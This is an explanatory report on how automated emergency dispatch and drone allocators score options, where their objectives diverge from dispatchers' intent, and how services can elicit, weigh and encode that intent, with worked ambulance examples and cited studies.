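# Matching automated emergency resource allocation to what operators intend

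## How automated allocators make emergency decisions

Automated emergency resource allocation uses software to recommend or decide which ambulance, drone, rescue team or treatment goes where, usually when time and resources are short. Such software is an *allocator*. The *operator* is the person responsible for the allocation at the time, such as a dispatcher, a medic or the controller of a drone mission. An allocator ranks options by criteria that somebody chose beforehand. These criteria can differ from *operator intent*, which is what operators would consider a good allocation in the situation at hand, including aims nobody has written down.

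Take a dispatcher with two calls and one free ambulance. One caller reports a man who has collapsed and is not breathing. The other reports a woman who has fallen and probably broken her wrist. Ambulance A is free, four minutes from the man and two from the woman. Ambulance B is handing over a patient at a hospital and will be free in three minutes, after which it needs another three to reach the man or nine to reach the woman. (The numbers are invented.) That leaves two sensible assignments:

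| Assignment | Man reached after | Woman reached after | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to the man, B to the woman | 4 min | 12 min | 8 min |
| A to the woman, B to the man | 6 min | 2 min | 4 min |

Almost any dispatcher would send A to the man. Software that minimises the mean response time sends A to the woman instead, and the man waits two minutes longer. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026), a study of dispatch for cardiac arrest, gives an idea of how much a delay can matter. It cites a model that puts survival at about 49% with immediate resuscitation and about 22% after a four-minute delay. Yet the software has not malfunctioned, because sending A to the woman gives the lower mean response time.

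The formula by which an allocator scores options and picks the best is its *objective function*. In this case it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i$$

where $t_i$ is the time from call $i$ until help arrives and $n$ is the number of calls. Response time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim, which for the man is survival.

A *weight* is a number that sets how much one aim counts relative to another. Suppose each of the man's minutes counts $w$ times as much as one of the woman's. Sending A to the man then scores $4w + 12$, and sending A to the woman scores $6w + 2$. Lower scores are better, so the software sends A to the man only if $w$ is above 5. If a manager thought a cardiac arrest was three times as urgent as a wrist injury and set $w$ to 3, the software would still send A to the woman.

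A *hard limit* is a condition every acceptable allocation must meet, regardless of its score. If the limit is that no suspected cardiac arrest may wait more than five minutes while some free ambulance could get there sooner, the allocator cannot send A to the woman, whatever the value of $w$.

An *objective gap* is a difference between what the objective function rewards and what operators intend. Sometimes it is visible in the list of inputs. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (Rautenstrauß and Schiffer, 2025) describes an allocator that tracks each ambulance's starting location and the sequence of jobs it has received. For each emergency, it records the location, the time of the request, the drop-off point, and how long the crew will be busy. It assigns an ambulance to each call, and sends a crew that has just finished to a queued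 call or a place to wait. Its score is the mean response time. None of the inputs records how ill the patient is, and when every ambulance is busy, calls queue in order of arrival. The first crew to come free therefore goes to whoever called first, even if someone else in the queue is more ill.

Actual dispatch can involve more choices than this. For a cardiac arrest, a dispatcher may also have to decide whether to send a second ambulance at the same time, and by which route.

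### Where the criteria sit

The simplest allocators follow a single fixed rule. The *closest-idle rule* always sends the nearest free vehicle. According to *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026), it is the most popular policy in the research literature among those that ignore how a dispatch affects later calls. A dispatcher can check it by looking at a map. However, it does not determine who comes first in the opening example, where A is the nearest free vehicle to both patients. That requires another criterion, such as a priority code or the order of the queue. Some variants use priority. One that Li and Saydam examined in 2016 sends the closest ambulance to high-priority calls and the least used ambulance that can arrive within a set response time to low-priority calls. Whoever adopts this variant accepts that a patient with a minor injury may wait longer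 for the benefit of the next caller. This is a value judgement, but it can be stated in one sentence and anyone can object to it.

Optimisers search the possible assignments for the one that scores best on a written objective function. Some of these functions also account for future calls. In 2007 Andersson and Värbrand used a measure of each region's preparedness, meaning its ability to respond to future requests, to choose both which ambulance to send and where to move the others. Anyone with access can read the criteria in the function, its weights and its hard limits, but may still not foresee the decisions they produce. The threshold of 5 in the example is not written in the function. It results from the function and that evening's geography, and different distances would give a different threshold.

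The criteria are harder to find in a policy learned from simulated or past data. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer wanted software that anticipates future calls. They worked out how to compute the best dispatches for a period in which every call is already known, and used these solutions as training examples. A statistical model then learned to imitate them using only the information available when each decision is made. In service, the model would convert the current state of the fleet into a set of numbers, and a conventional optimiser would use those numbers to choose a dispatch.

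In a computer study using San Francisco's 911 data, the learned policies cut mean response time by up to 30% compared with current industry practice. The 30% figure comes from the best of several scenarios. Older methods had achieved cuts of roughly 7% to 10% in comparable set-ups. Such a system is awkward to judge because the written objective shaped only the training examples, while the fitted model makes the dispatch decisions. Where the model imitates those examples poorly, the policy departs from the objective in ways nobody chose.

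A language model can allocate resources from instructions, without a formula. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for search and rescue, firefighting and monitoring industrial sites. An operator gives an order in ordinary language. A coordinating component works out what the operator wants and splits it into sub-tasks. A second component finds the places on a map that also shows drones and tracked first responders. A third picks suitable drones by availability and context, and passes the coordinates to conventional flight software. The criteria for choosing drones come partly from the instructions and partly from what the model learned in training about what "suitable" means.

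Some allocators let an operator state a new aim in a sentence during an incident, but there may be no score to inspect afterwards. Merritt and colleagues have demonstrated a prototype of this kind in live control of ground vehicles and drones, but their position paper does not measure how often the prototype picks the drones an experienced controller would have picked.

Real systems mix these kinds. In the San Francisco system, a learned model feeds an optimiser, and in the drone prototype, language models call fixed tools. It therefore makes sense to look for the criteria in each component separately.

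### Who decides, and in how many seconds

An allocator can recommend a dispatch, act unless the operator vetoes it, or act alone. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing. An ambulance stays at its station if the operator doesn't respond to a recommendation, but leaves if the operator has a veto and doesn't use it. When the allocator acts alone, the operator can't affect the dispatch once the criteria are set.

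Vendors and researchers tend to describe systems that recommend actions for a person to approve. Motorola Solutions, which sells software to emergency centres, advertises a tool that prepares incident records from transcribed radio traffic, "pending final dispatcher confirmation". In Merritt and colleagues' prototype, the operator previews and approves every drone movement before it happens.

Taking time to confirm a recommendation can reduce a cardiac-arrest patient's chance of survival. The survival figures above fall by 27 percentage points over four minutes, a little under seven points a minute. If the loss were even across those minutes, twenty seconds spent reading and confirming a recommendation would lower the patient's chance of survival by about two points. The wrong dispatch in the opening example lost two minutes. By this rough estimate, a twenty-second check improves survival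 overall only if it catches such an error in more than one in six cardiac-arrest dispatches. A centre might therefore prefer a veto, under which the crew starts driving while the dispatcher checks. This arrangement suits treatment much less well, because a dispatcher can turn an ambulance round but nobody can take back a dose of a scarce drug once it has been given.

Very short decision times also make the arrangements harder to tell apart in practice. A dispatcher who is talking to a caller when a ten-second veto window opens will probably miss it, so the allocator in effect acts alone. An operator who has only seconds to accept a recommendation may show automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. When there are minutes to spare, as in planning a drone search or moving idle ambulances between stations, the operator can compare alternatives and check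 what each would leave uncovered, so having the allocator only recommend has little downside.

If approving a drone's movement takes half a minute, approving one movement for each of twelve drones takes six minutes of an operator's attention. Merritt and colleagues point out that assigning one operator to each vehicle becomes unworkable as the number of drones grows. They propose letting operators set aims and constraints for the whole group while keeping the ability to redirect a single drone. A buyer can learn little from a supplier's assurance that "a human approves every decision" unless the supplier also states how many decisions there are and how long the human has for each.

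### Bad dispatches with other causes

Suppose ambulance A went to the woman and the dispatcher is angry about it. The cause may be the objective function or one of several other things, each of which needs a different fix.

The forecast may have been wrong. The software expected B to leave the hospital at once and reach the man before A could, but the handover took 15 minutes. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* treats driving time as the main source of uncertainty in response time, so such errors are probably common.

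The software may also have lacked data. The same study describes a dispatch rule that simplifies operations but ignores real-time traffic. If a crash closed the road between A and the man, software using such a rule would still estimate the trip at four minutes.

A plain software fault is different again: a programmer reversed a sort order, say, and the screen shows the worst option at the top.

One way to find out why an allocator made a choice the dispatcher objects to is to rerun the incident with the true times and the missing facts filled in. If the choice changes, the forecast or the data were at fault. If the software picks an option that scores worse on its own formula than another available option, there is a bug (or, in a learned policy, an imperfect imitation, which is harder to fix). If the inputs are right, the choice has the best score and the dispatcher still objects, there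 is an objective gap, which better maps and faster computers will not close.

Some cases are hard to classify. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's allocator has no field for severity, which looks like missing data, but adding the field would change nothing unless the formula also used it.

### How far such systems are in use

In late 2026, most AI in emergency call centres seems to work on calls rather than assign vehicles. In the United States, CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an information sheet from the federal cybersecurity agency, described AI as gradually entering the centres as a decision-support tool. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, lists its uses as triaging calls, transcribing audio, translating and reducing non-emergency calls. It reports that AI tools cut non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at the Jeffcom 911 centre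 and by 36% on average in Monterey County. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that short-staffed centres elsewhere are doing the same.

Call software can still affect who gets an ambulance. The Seattle Fire Department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and that the warning went unaddressed. It adds that experts now want the department to suspend the tool until a public evaluation is complete. If software assesses a call wrongly because of the caller's accent, and a dispatcher or an allocator relies on that assessment, the wrong patient may wait even if the allocation criteria are sound.

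In the most recent survey figures, Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) apparently covers the same survey, by the professional association APCO International and the vendor RapidSOS. Its larger share presumably comes from the looser word "exploring". The 42% includes trials and evaluations as well as live use, and the three leading applications all concern calls, so it is not an estimate of how many centres let AI choose or recommend vehicles. That share is probably much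 smaller.

Allocation by fixed rule is common practice. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer write that dispatchers mainly apply rules such as sending the closest available ambulance and returning it to a fixed station afterwards. There is little public evidence of learned policies or language models choosing vehicles in live dispatch.

In Israel, the volunteer service United Hatzalah introduced 20 ambulances in August 2026 that wait where software predicts the next calls. i24NEWS's *United Hatzalah deploys AI-powered ambulance network to predict medical emergencies* (2026) lists the inputs as past emergencies, traffic, weather and demographic trends. The forecasts look 10 to 30 minutes ahead. Dov Maisel, the organisation's vice president of operations, puts their accuracy at about 90% and says that crews can often reach patients in 90 seconds to three minutes. Both are the organisation's own figures,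 and the 90% is hard to interpret without knowing how large an area counts as a correct prediction. Placing ambulances by predicted demand also leaves districts with few expected calls further from help, unless somebody sets a hard limit on the distance.

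## Establishing what operators mean by a good choice

Whether to set such a limit, and at what distance, depends on what the service is trying to achieve, and the people who write the software can't settle that themselves. Before writing a formula, they can try to learn what operators intend by reading the service's written rules, watching operators work, and studying records of their past choices.

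### Written protocols and standing orders

The easiest way to start is to collect every protocol, standing order and working agreement that affects which vehicle goes where, and rewrite each one as a condition and an action.

In October 2022 three Dutch ambulance services, RAV Brabant MWN, RAV Brabant Zuidoost and Witte Kruis Zeeland (2022), consulted suppliers about an AI tool for two regional control rooms. *Informatie over proces inzetvoorstel (IV) en voorwaard scheppend (VWS)*, a Dutch process description from that procurement, sets out how the dispatchers already worked. Their software listed vehicles by estimated time to the scene, and the working agreement was to follow its proposal. In the Zeeland and West Brabant room the basic rule was to send the nearest unit, but dispatchers could pass over it if its crew was about to finish a shift, or if the vehicle needed restocking or cleaning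 and the call wasn't a dire emergency. They could also choose an ambulance slightly further away because of where the patient had to go afterwards.

Such documents sometimes contain numbers that a programmer can use directly. In central and western Brabant, dispatchers try to keep five advanced-life-support ambulances free at all times, and as crews become free, they fill the stations at Waalwijk, Moerdijk, Gilze and Etten-Leur in that order.

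The same description shows that written rules can be incomplete. Two of the East Brabant agreements were missing from the document system, and Brabant-Zuidoost, one of the regions involved, had no agreements on file there. The description also lists "experience" and "insight", which are hard to turn into a formula, among the things dispatchers consider when spreading vehicles over the region.

A rule may also exist for a reason unrelated to choosing well. East Brabant told its dispatchers to use the software's proposal for urgent jobs after several incidents in which a dispatcher assigned an ambulance but the crew got no alert. Using the proposal sends the alert automatically. An outsider reading the rule would probably think the service trusted the software's ranking.

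### Watching operators and asking them

Observation means sitting with operators through busy and quiet shifts, noting what they decide and what they knew at the time, and asking them about those decisions later, when they are not under pressure. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, did this at the desk in Wales that sends critical-care teams by helicopter or fast car to give intensive-care treatment at the scene. Two people, one of them a clinician, share the desk for twelve-hour shifts. The control centre receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, and the pair send a team to about 15.

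A researcher spent more than 50 hours in the workplace and about another 50 in meetings and discussions, then recorded the pair's interactions for 22 hours over five shifts. The pair's choice involves at least three decisions, though it looks like one from outside. They first decide which calls on the list to open. After reading the details, they decide whether to find out more, usually by listening to the live call or contacting someone at the scene. Then they decide whether to send a team. They open over half of all calls, but investigate fewer than 2% closely enough to reach the last step.

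The researcher learned some things that would be hard to get from a protocol. When ordinary ambulances are badly delayed, a critical-care team can finish treatment but be unable to leave because no crew has arrived to take over, so the pair become more protective of their teams. On a quiet shift they also have time to open borderline calls that they would skip on a busy one, so an allocator with a single cut-off would get one of those shifts wrong.

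Staff agreed very strongly that algorithmic help belonged in the early part of this work, and they preferred to have it at the first decision. They were reluctant to let software suggest dispatches directly. One reason was that they thought checking a suggestion would require a person to review the call in the same depth, or at least to see the software's reasoning and evidence, including whether the information came from a paramedic, a bystander or the patient. They also said a colleague can answer "why?" in a few words, whereas they expected software to be long-winded and hard to question. Another reason was that staff hear things in a call that change what they ask next. For example, if a baby is crying in the background of a call about a choking child, the clinician asks whether that baby is the patient.

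The staff also objected that an automated system would lack information they have. They know which nearby crew has which skills (the official listing is often wrong), which hospital is short of beds and which team started the day with faulty equipment. They keep this in their heads or on paper, and entering every change into a system would take their attention away from patients.

These were opinions about a tool that didn't yet exist, and the worry about long-winded answers may fade as people use better software. The information problem seems harder to solve, since no model can use a fact that nobody has entered. Wilson and colleagues chose a simple score beside each call in the existing list, where clinicians could also correct a few cases per shift with little effort.

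Observation's main weakness is that it covers few people. This study covered a single desk, and even there, working styles differed. One pair asked each other for updates on the general situation 11 times in the busiest hour of their shift. Another pair, which included one of the same people, did so only twice in the busiest hour of theirs. Interviews are cheaper and can cover more workplaces. Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026), in *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, interviewed 13 Swedish dispatchers about how they set priorities when ambulances run short. A sample this small can reveal an unwritten aim, but it can't show how many dispatchers share it, and people don't always describe their own decisions accurately.

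### Records of past decisions

Dispatch records cover far more decisions than anyone could watch. In *Formalization and Improvement of Ambulance Dispatching in Brabant-Zuidoost* (2019), Theeuwes, van Houtum and colleagues reconstructed what the dispatcher could see in more than 5,000 past dispatches from the region that had no working agreements on file. This included the urgency of the call, the driving time and status of each available ambulance, and how much sending it would weaken coverage of the region. They then fitted a decision tree, a model that predicts a choice through a series of simple questions. Dispatchers can read such a tree and object to parts of it.

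The tree predicted the dispatchers' choices about as well as the closest-idle rule when ambulances were plentiful and far better when they were scarce, though the summary of the work gives no percentages. Theeuwes and colleagues combined the tree with their knowledge of the job to make a shorter rule. It starts from the nearest ambulance but adds penalties for a vehicle's status, its region and the time left in its crew's shift. In an invented example, the rule might add a four-minute penalty to an ambulance six minutes away because its crew is about to go home, and so choose one eight minutes away.

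The control rooms in the Dutch procurement had written down much the same exceptions, covering crews near the end of a shift, vehicles not yet ready and units from a neighbouring region. This suggests that the tree reflects real practice.

The researchers tested four changes to the captured rule in a simulation, and two of them helped. One redirects ambulances from less urgent calls to more urgent ones while they are on their way. The other reconsiders current assignments whenever a crew becomes free. On-time arrivals at highly urgent calls rose by 0.77 percentage points, about as much as seven extra eight-hour shifts a week would achieve. This gain came from the two changes rather than from imitating dispatchers. The dispatchers saw serious potential in the new rule, but better punctuality doesn't show that it is closer to what they want.

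Learning from what happened to patients, instead of from what operators chose, can give a wrong picture of which dispatches were good. Wilson and colleagues looked at records of whether a critical-care team, once sent, had given critical care. A dispatch with no recorded treatment looks like a mistake, even if the patient died before the team could begin or the team rightly stayed with a fragile patient on the way to hospital without having to step in. Patients who needed a team and never got one hardly appear in the routine data.

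### Working back from choices to weights

A decision tree can predict operators' choices without showing how much weight they give each aim relative to the others. Inverse optimisation tries to estimate those weights. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, describe it as the reverse of ordinary optimisation, since it starts with the decisions and finds an objective, or limits, that would make them optimal or nearly so.

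If the dispatcher in the opening example sends ambulance A to the man, and we assume that this was the best choice by the dispatcher's own lights, then by the scoring used there $w$, the weight on the man's minutes, must be at least 5. Suppose the same dispatcher meets a cardiac arrest and a broken wrist on two more evenings, again with invented numbers:

| Evening | Option that favours the man | Option that favours the woman | Dispatcher favours | Implied weight |
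|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man 4 min, woman 12 min | man 6 min, woman 2 min | the man | at least 5 |
| 2 | man 5 min, woman 20 min | man 6 min, woman 8 min | the woman | at most 12 |
| 3 | man 7 min, woman 22 min | man 8 min, woman 7 min | the man | at least 15 |

After two evenings, the weight lies between 5 and 12. More records narrow this range only if they contain different trade-offs. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) points out that many objectives can explain the same decision and that seeing the decision again doesn't rule any of them out. A hundred repeats of the first evening would still show only that the weight is at least 5. Quiet shifts are also uninformative, because sending the nearest ambulance is then a good choice under almost any weights.

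The third evening contradicts the second, so no weight fits all three. Many methods then look for the best imperfect fit. One way is to take the amount by which the chosen option scores worse than the alternative, square it, and make the total as small as possible. The first evening adds nothing to the total near the solution, which leaves

$$\min_w\; (w-12)^2 + (15-w)^2$$

and the answer is $w = 13.5$. With that weight, software would make the opposite choice to the dispatcher's on both the second and the third evening. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, describes the general problem: when some of the observed choices were not optimal, existing methods learn "compromise weights".

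Suppose the dispatcher misread the screen on the third evening and thought the woman would wait 12 minutes, not 22. With 12 in the table, the choice implies only that $w$ is at least 5, and the choices on all three evenings are consistent. The same is true if the dispatcher read the screen correctly but knew of another crew, missing from the record, that could reach her in 12 minutes. In both cases the fitted weight of 13.5 is wrong, and an analyst could not tell from the data which had happened.

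Habits are harder to detect because they are consistent. If dispatchers always avoid sending crews near the end of a shift, the method will fit a penalty for sending those crews very well, whether dispatchers avoid it to keep tired people off the road, to save overtime or because a former supervisor insisted. Existing software also affects dispatchers' choices. An East Brabant dispatcher may have accepted a proposal mainly to get the automatic alert, so weights fitted to those records would partly reproduce the old software's ranking.

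*Inverse Learning* (2020) states the underlying assumption that the past decisions came from an expert or user who was trying to optimise something. The calculation runs without this assumption, but the results are more meaningful when it holds. When it doesn't, Kitaoka proposes looking for weights whose best option beats the recorded one on every component. This would help where a dispatcher overlooked an ambulance that could have reached both patients sooner, but not on the three evenings above, where each option is worse for somebody.

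It therefore seems sensible to ask operators whether they agree with the trade-off a fitted weight implies, in this case whether they would make the woman wait 15 minutes longer to reach the man one minute sooner. Developers can follow up with scenario questions, which measure one person's judgement on fixed facts, and with replay, which runs the allocator on recorded incidents.

### Whose intent counts

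So far we have considered one dispatcher with one set of aims. The Dutch services were buying for a whole workforce, and in their *Business requirements* they asked for visible calculations and for dispatch proposals that were uniform and did not depend on the individual dispatcher. There is a good case for uniformity, since a patient's wait shouldn't depend on who is on shift. But dispatchers are also the people who know when the top vehicle on the list isn't really free, and a tool that ignored them for consistency would lose that knowledge.

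People in different roles also see different parts of the problem. In *Ethical challenges experienced by prehospital emergency personnel*, ambulance crews acknowledged that dispatch centres sometimes have very little information when they set priorities, and may judge a case to be much more serious than it proves to be at the scene. One crew member described spending an hour and a half driving a patient with a broken finger to hospital, knowing that a major crash could happen in the meantime. A service can check how far dispatchers and crews differ by comparing the priority dispatchers gave each call with the crew's own assessment, as Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues (2023) did in Finland in *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*.

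Dividing authority resolves such disagreements better than averaging the views. If half the dispatchers always send the nearest ambulance and half hold one back for the next call, a weight set between the two may produce dispatches that neither half would defend. Emergency services already divide authority. At the Welsh desk, a clinician decides whether to send a team, while the team's leader and the pilot decide how it travels, and the pilot makes the final decision on flying conditions. A senior doctor who gives advice stays out of operations that day, away from the pressure of the scene.

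An allocator can follow the judgment of whoever is responsible for each decision. The medical director decides how long a patient with a minor injury may wait so that someone with a more serious injury can be helped first, and answers for that decision afterwards. The commander at a major incident may hold ambulances back for casualties whom rescuers haven't reached yet, even though the dispatcher has calls waiting. The dispatcher judges whether a particular vehicle is fit to go.

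The public doesn't make dispatch decisions, but it bears the consequences and has some say through government. The Netherlands, for instance, sets a national target of reaching at least 95% of highly urgent calls within 15 minutes. If a service wants to depart from such a target because its doctors think another aim matters more, it should argue for the change openly. Changing a weight in the system without saying so would take the decision away from the people entitled to make it.

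### What to write down

A usable statement of intent is short enough for a dispatcher to read and definite enough for a programmer to test. For an imaginary service it might begin like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Aims | Reach life-threatening calls as early as possible. After that, keep five ambulances free for the next ones. |
| Exceptions | Pass over an ambulance that needs cleaning, unless the call is life-threatening. |
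| Forbidden outcomes | A life-threatening call waits while a suitable free ambulance stays in reserve. |
| Who may change them | The medical director may change the aims and forbidden outcomes. The duty manager may change the number five for one shift. The dispatcher may override any single dispatch. |

The words "after that" matter because they rank the aims. Without a ranking or a rate for trading one aim against another, whoever sets the weights makes the hard choices. Each exception needs a condition that the software can check from the data it receives. If that data doesn't show when a vehicle needs cleaning, the dispatcher has to handle that exception. Forbidden outcomes can become hard limits. Two dispatchers who had no part in writing the wording can test it by applying it to the same dozen old cases and seeing whether they make the same choices.

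Each entry should also include a date and a reason. East Brabant's rule about using the software's proposal made sense while using the proposal was the reliable way to alert a crew. If a new system alerts crews however the dispatcher assigns them, the service can drop the rule, but only if somebody recorded the reason for it.

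## Choosing what to optimise and how to combine several aims

To turn a statement of intent into software, somebody must also choose which measurable quantities stand for the aims and how the software combines those quantities when the aims conflict. Either choice can create an objective gap, even when everybody agrees on what the service is for.

### Coverage and survival

Many ambulance services judge themselves by *coverage*, the share of calls they reach within a time standard. *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival* (Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan, 2007) describes reaching 90% of urgent calls within eight minutes as perhaps the most common standard. Coverage is easy to explain and compute, and researchers still use it. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer used a ten-minute standard to assign home stations to ambulances in their San Francisco study.

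Erkut and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Towns A and B are 18 minutes apart and must share one station. A produces ten calls and B produces one. Under a nine-minute standard, a station at A covers ten calls and a station halfway between the towns covers all eleven. Software that maximises coverage therefore picks the halfway point, and every patient waits nine minutes.

They instead count expected survivors, and suppose the chance of surviving a wait of $t$ minutes is $e^{-t}$. The halfway station now saves 0.0014 people and the station at A saves ten, over 7,000 times as many. They admit the example is "pathological". Under this survival curve, almost two thirds of patients die in the first minute.

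It is more informative to redo the sum with a curve fitted to real patients. Erkut and colleagues quote one that Valenzuela and others estimated in 1997 from cardiac arrests in Tucson and in King County, Washington:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.260 + 0.106\,c + 0.139\,d}}$$

Here $c$ is the number of minutes from collapse to resuscitation by hand, and $d$ the number of minutes to a shock from a defibrillator. Suppose that the ambulance leaves at the moment of collapse, that no bystander helps and that the crew does both things on arrival. Then $c$ and $d$ both equal the travel time $t$, and the exponent becomes $-0.260 + 0.245\,t$. The chance of survival is 56% with no wait, 33% after four minutes, 13% after nine and 1.6% after eighteen. (This is rather more hopeful than the curve behind the 49% and 22% in the opening example.)

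The halfway station now saves $11 \times 0.125$, or about 1.38 people, and the station at A saves $10 \times 0.565 + 0.016$, or about 5.66. The difference has shrunk from 7,000-fold to fourfold, but choosing the site by coverage still loses about three quarters of the survivors. Another curve that Erkut and colleagues quote, from Ontario, gives lower chances of survival throughout and includes patients whose heart rhythm doesn't respond to a shock. With that curve, the halfway station saves 0.50 people and the station at A saves 3.37.

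Real cities are less extreme than the example of two towns on a road. Erkut and colleagues used data from Edmonton, Canada, with 180 places where calls arise and 16 possible station sites, to plan for every number of stations from one to 16. In the worst case, the plan with the best coverage had 7.7% fewer expected survivors than the plan that maximised survival. Under the coverage plan, expected survivors fell when the number of stations rose from eight to nine. This can happen because a coverage plan will rearrange stations to bring an outlying area just inside the standard, where the chance of survival is already low.

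Plans that minimised mean distance had up to 23.5% fewer survivors. In a mean, a 20-minute wait counts twice as much as a ten-minute one, although a cardiac-arrest patient has little chance of surviving either. Minimising the mean can therefore lengthen the shortest trips, where a minute matters most, to shorten the longest ones. The software in the opening example has the same weakness because it minimised mean response time.

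The case against coverage weakens as the model becomes more realistic. Once Erkut and colleagues let travel times vary, coverage plans lost at most about 5% of survivors and less than 1% on average. With variable travel times, an ambulance is more likely to reach an address six minutes away within the standard than one eight minutes away, so expected coverage falls gradually with distance, much as survival does. When they also allowed for ambulances being busy, neither objective was clearly better. The survival plan did better in 43 of 126 combinations of fleet size and workload, the coverage plan did better in 32, and the rest were ties. Mean response time didn't improve as an objective in the same way. Replacing it with survival still gained 6.5% on average, though their method for minimising the mean may not always have found the true minimum.

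There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The study applied a cardiac-arrest curve to every urgent call, although chest pain, cardiac arrest and other heart problems made up only about 17% of the highest-priority calls in nearby Calgary. It also judged all the plans by expected survivors, which favours the survival plan. Erkut and colleagues tried three survival curves and got the same stations each time, but one curve was exactly half of another, and halving everyone's chances cannot change which plan saves the most people.

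Later results are also mixed. *Coverage, survivability or response time* (2016), a simulation study, found that maximising survival did better than the alternatives on both survival and coverage. van Barneveld, Jagtenberg and colleagues simulated moving idle ambulances in the Netherlands and found only slight differences between a yes-or-no test of lateness and a gradual curve drawn from expert opinion. So coverage isn't always a bad proxy, but it seems to do the most harm where there are few stations and the model treats travel times as certain.

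A service that keeps a time standard also has to choose the number of minutes, and this can decide which plan looks best. *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (2026) tested changes to the ambulance service around Rieti in Italy against thresholds from ten minutes to an hour. Adding a round-the-clock ambulance at the Rieti fire station was the most effective change tested. Another arrangement improved coverage at some thresholds and worsened it at others, so whether it looked like an improvement depended on the threshold chosen.

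### Fewer late arrivals, longer waits

The same problem arises in choosing which ambulance to send. *Dynamic ambulance dispatching* (Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2016) compared the rule of sending the closest idle ambulance with a method designed to reduce late arrivals. In a simulation of the Dutch region of Utrecht, the method cut late arrivals by 18% but raised the mean response time by 37%.

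The method has two steps. It first looks for free ambulances that can reach the patient within 12 minutes. Among these, it sends the one whose departure does least harm to coverage of the region. To measure the harm, it assumes that each ambulance is busy a fraction $q$ of the time. If $k$ ambulances are within reach of a district that produces a share $d$ of all calls, the district's expected coverage is

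$$d\,(1 - q^k)$$

and losing one of the $k$ reduces this by $d\,(1-q)\,q^{k-1}$. With $q$ at 0.3, taking away a district's only ambulance lowers the share of its calls that the service can expect to cover by 70 percentage points. Taking one of two lowers it by 21 points, and taking one of three by about 6. The method therefore prefers to take ambulances from places that have several.

The mean response time goes up because the score treats a three-minute response and an eleven-minute response as equally good, so the method can pass over a nearby ambulance to keep it free for another call. If no ambulance can arrive within 12 minutes, the call counts as late whichever one is sent, so the method chooses among all the free ambulances by coverage alone.

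*Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning* (Jagtenberg, 2016), the thesis that contains the full study, describes a case of this from a related method, tested with only eight ambulances. Some districts in the east of the region are within 12 minutes of only one base. When that base's ambulance is busy and a call comes in from one of these districts, the next closest ambulance is the only other one covering the east. The computed policy tends to leave it where it is and send one from the west, which a dispatcher would have some trouble explaining to the patient. The patient's extra wait doesn't affect the score, because the call was going to be late anyway.

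The 18% and 37% come from a larger test with 19 ambulances, a call every ten minutes on average and 5,000 simulated hours for each rule. Late arrivals fell from 5.3% to 4.3% of calls, but the mean response time rose by almost two and a half minutes, from 390 to 535 seconds. On the Valenzuela curve, a cardiac-arrest patient's chance of survival is 21% after a wait of 390 seconds and 13% after 535 seconds. This is only a rough guide to the effect on patients, since waits vary and most calls aren't cardiac arrests, but it suggests that the method could lead to more deaths while improving the official figure.

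Jagtenberg and colleagues don't claim that their method is preferable in practice. The thesis concludes that people who defend the closest-idle rule should stop arguing that no alternative would reduce late arrivals by much, and argue instead that nobody has shown how to reduce them substantially while also improving response times overall.

A follow-up study, *Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services* (Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei, 2016), calculated the best possible result for a dispatcher who knew every future call in advance. Late arrivals came to about 3.5% with the closest-idle rule, 2.6% with the new method and 1.5% with perfect foresight. The new method thus closes nearly half the gap between the closest-idle rule and perfect foresight, which is a good result judged by late arrivals alone. But this measures how well the software optimises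 its objective function, and a service would still have to decide whether that objective is the one it wants.

### Weighted sums, priority order and hard limits

If late arrivals and mean response time each miss something, a service can use several measures at once. The choice of site may then depend heavily on how the service combines them, as the example of the two towns shows. Suppose there is a third possible site on the road, four minutes from A and 14 from B, and the service cares about both the number of survivors and the longest time any caller waits.

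| Station | Expected survivors | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| At A | 5.66 | 18 min |
| Near A | 3.31 | 14 min |
| Halfway | 1.38 | 9 min |

A *weighted sum* turns both measures into a single score, in this case

$$\text{survivors} - w \times \text{longest wait}$$

The weight $w$ is the number of survivors the service would give up to shorten the longest wait by one minute. The station at A scores best if $w$ is below about 0.48, and the halfway station scores best if $w$ is above that. The site near A never scores best, because it beats the station at A only if $w$ is above 0.59 and the halfway station only if $w$ is below 0.39.

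Rounding doesn't cause this. Moving the station from A to the site near A loses 0.59 survivors for each minute it takes off the longest wait. Moving it on to the halfway point loses only 0.39 per minute, because survival falls steeply at first and then flattens out. In a weighted sum, any weights that justify the first move therefore also justify the second.

Yet a manager could sensibly want the site near A. "Save as many people as you can, but nobody should wait more than 15 minutes" is a clear instruction. A hard 15-minute limit rules out the station at A, and the site near A saves more people than the other remaining site. So managers cannot express some intentions as weights on the measures at hand.

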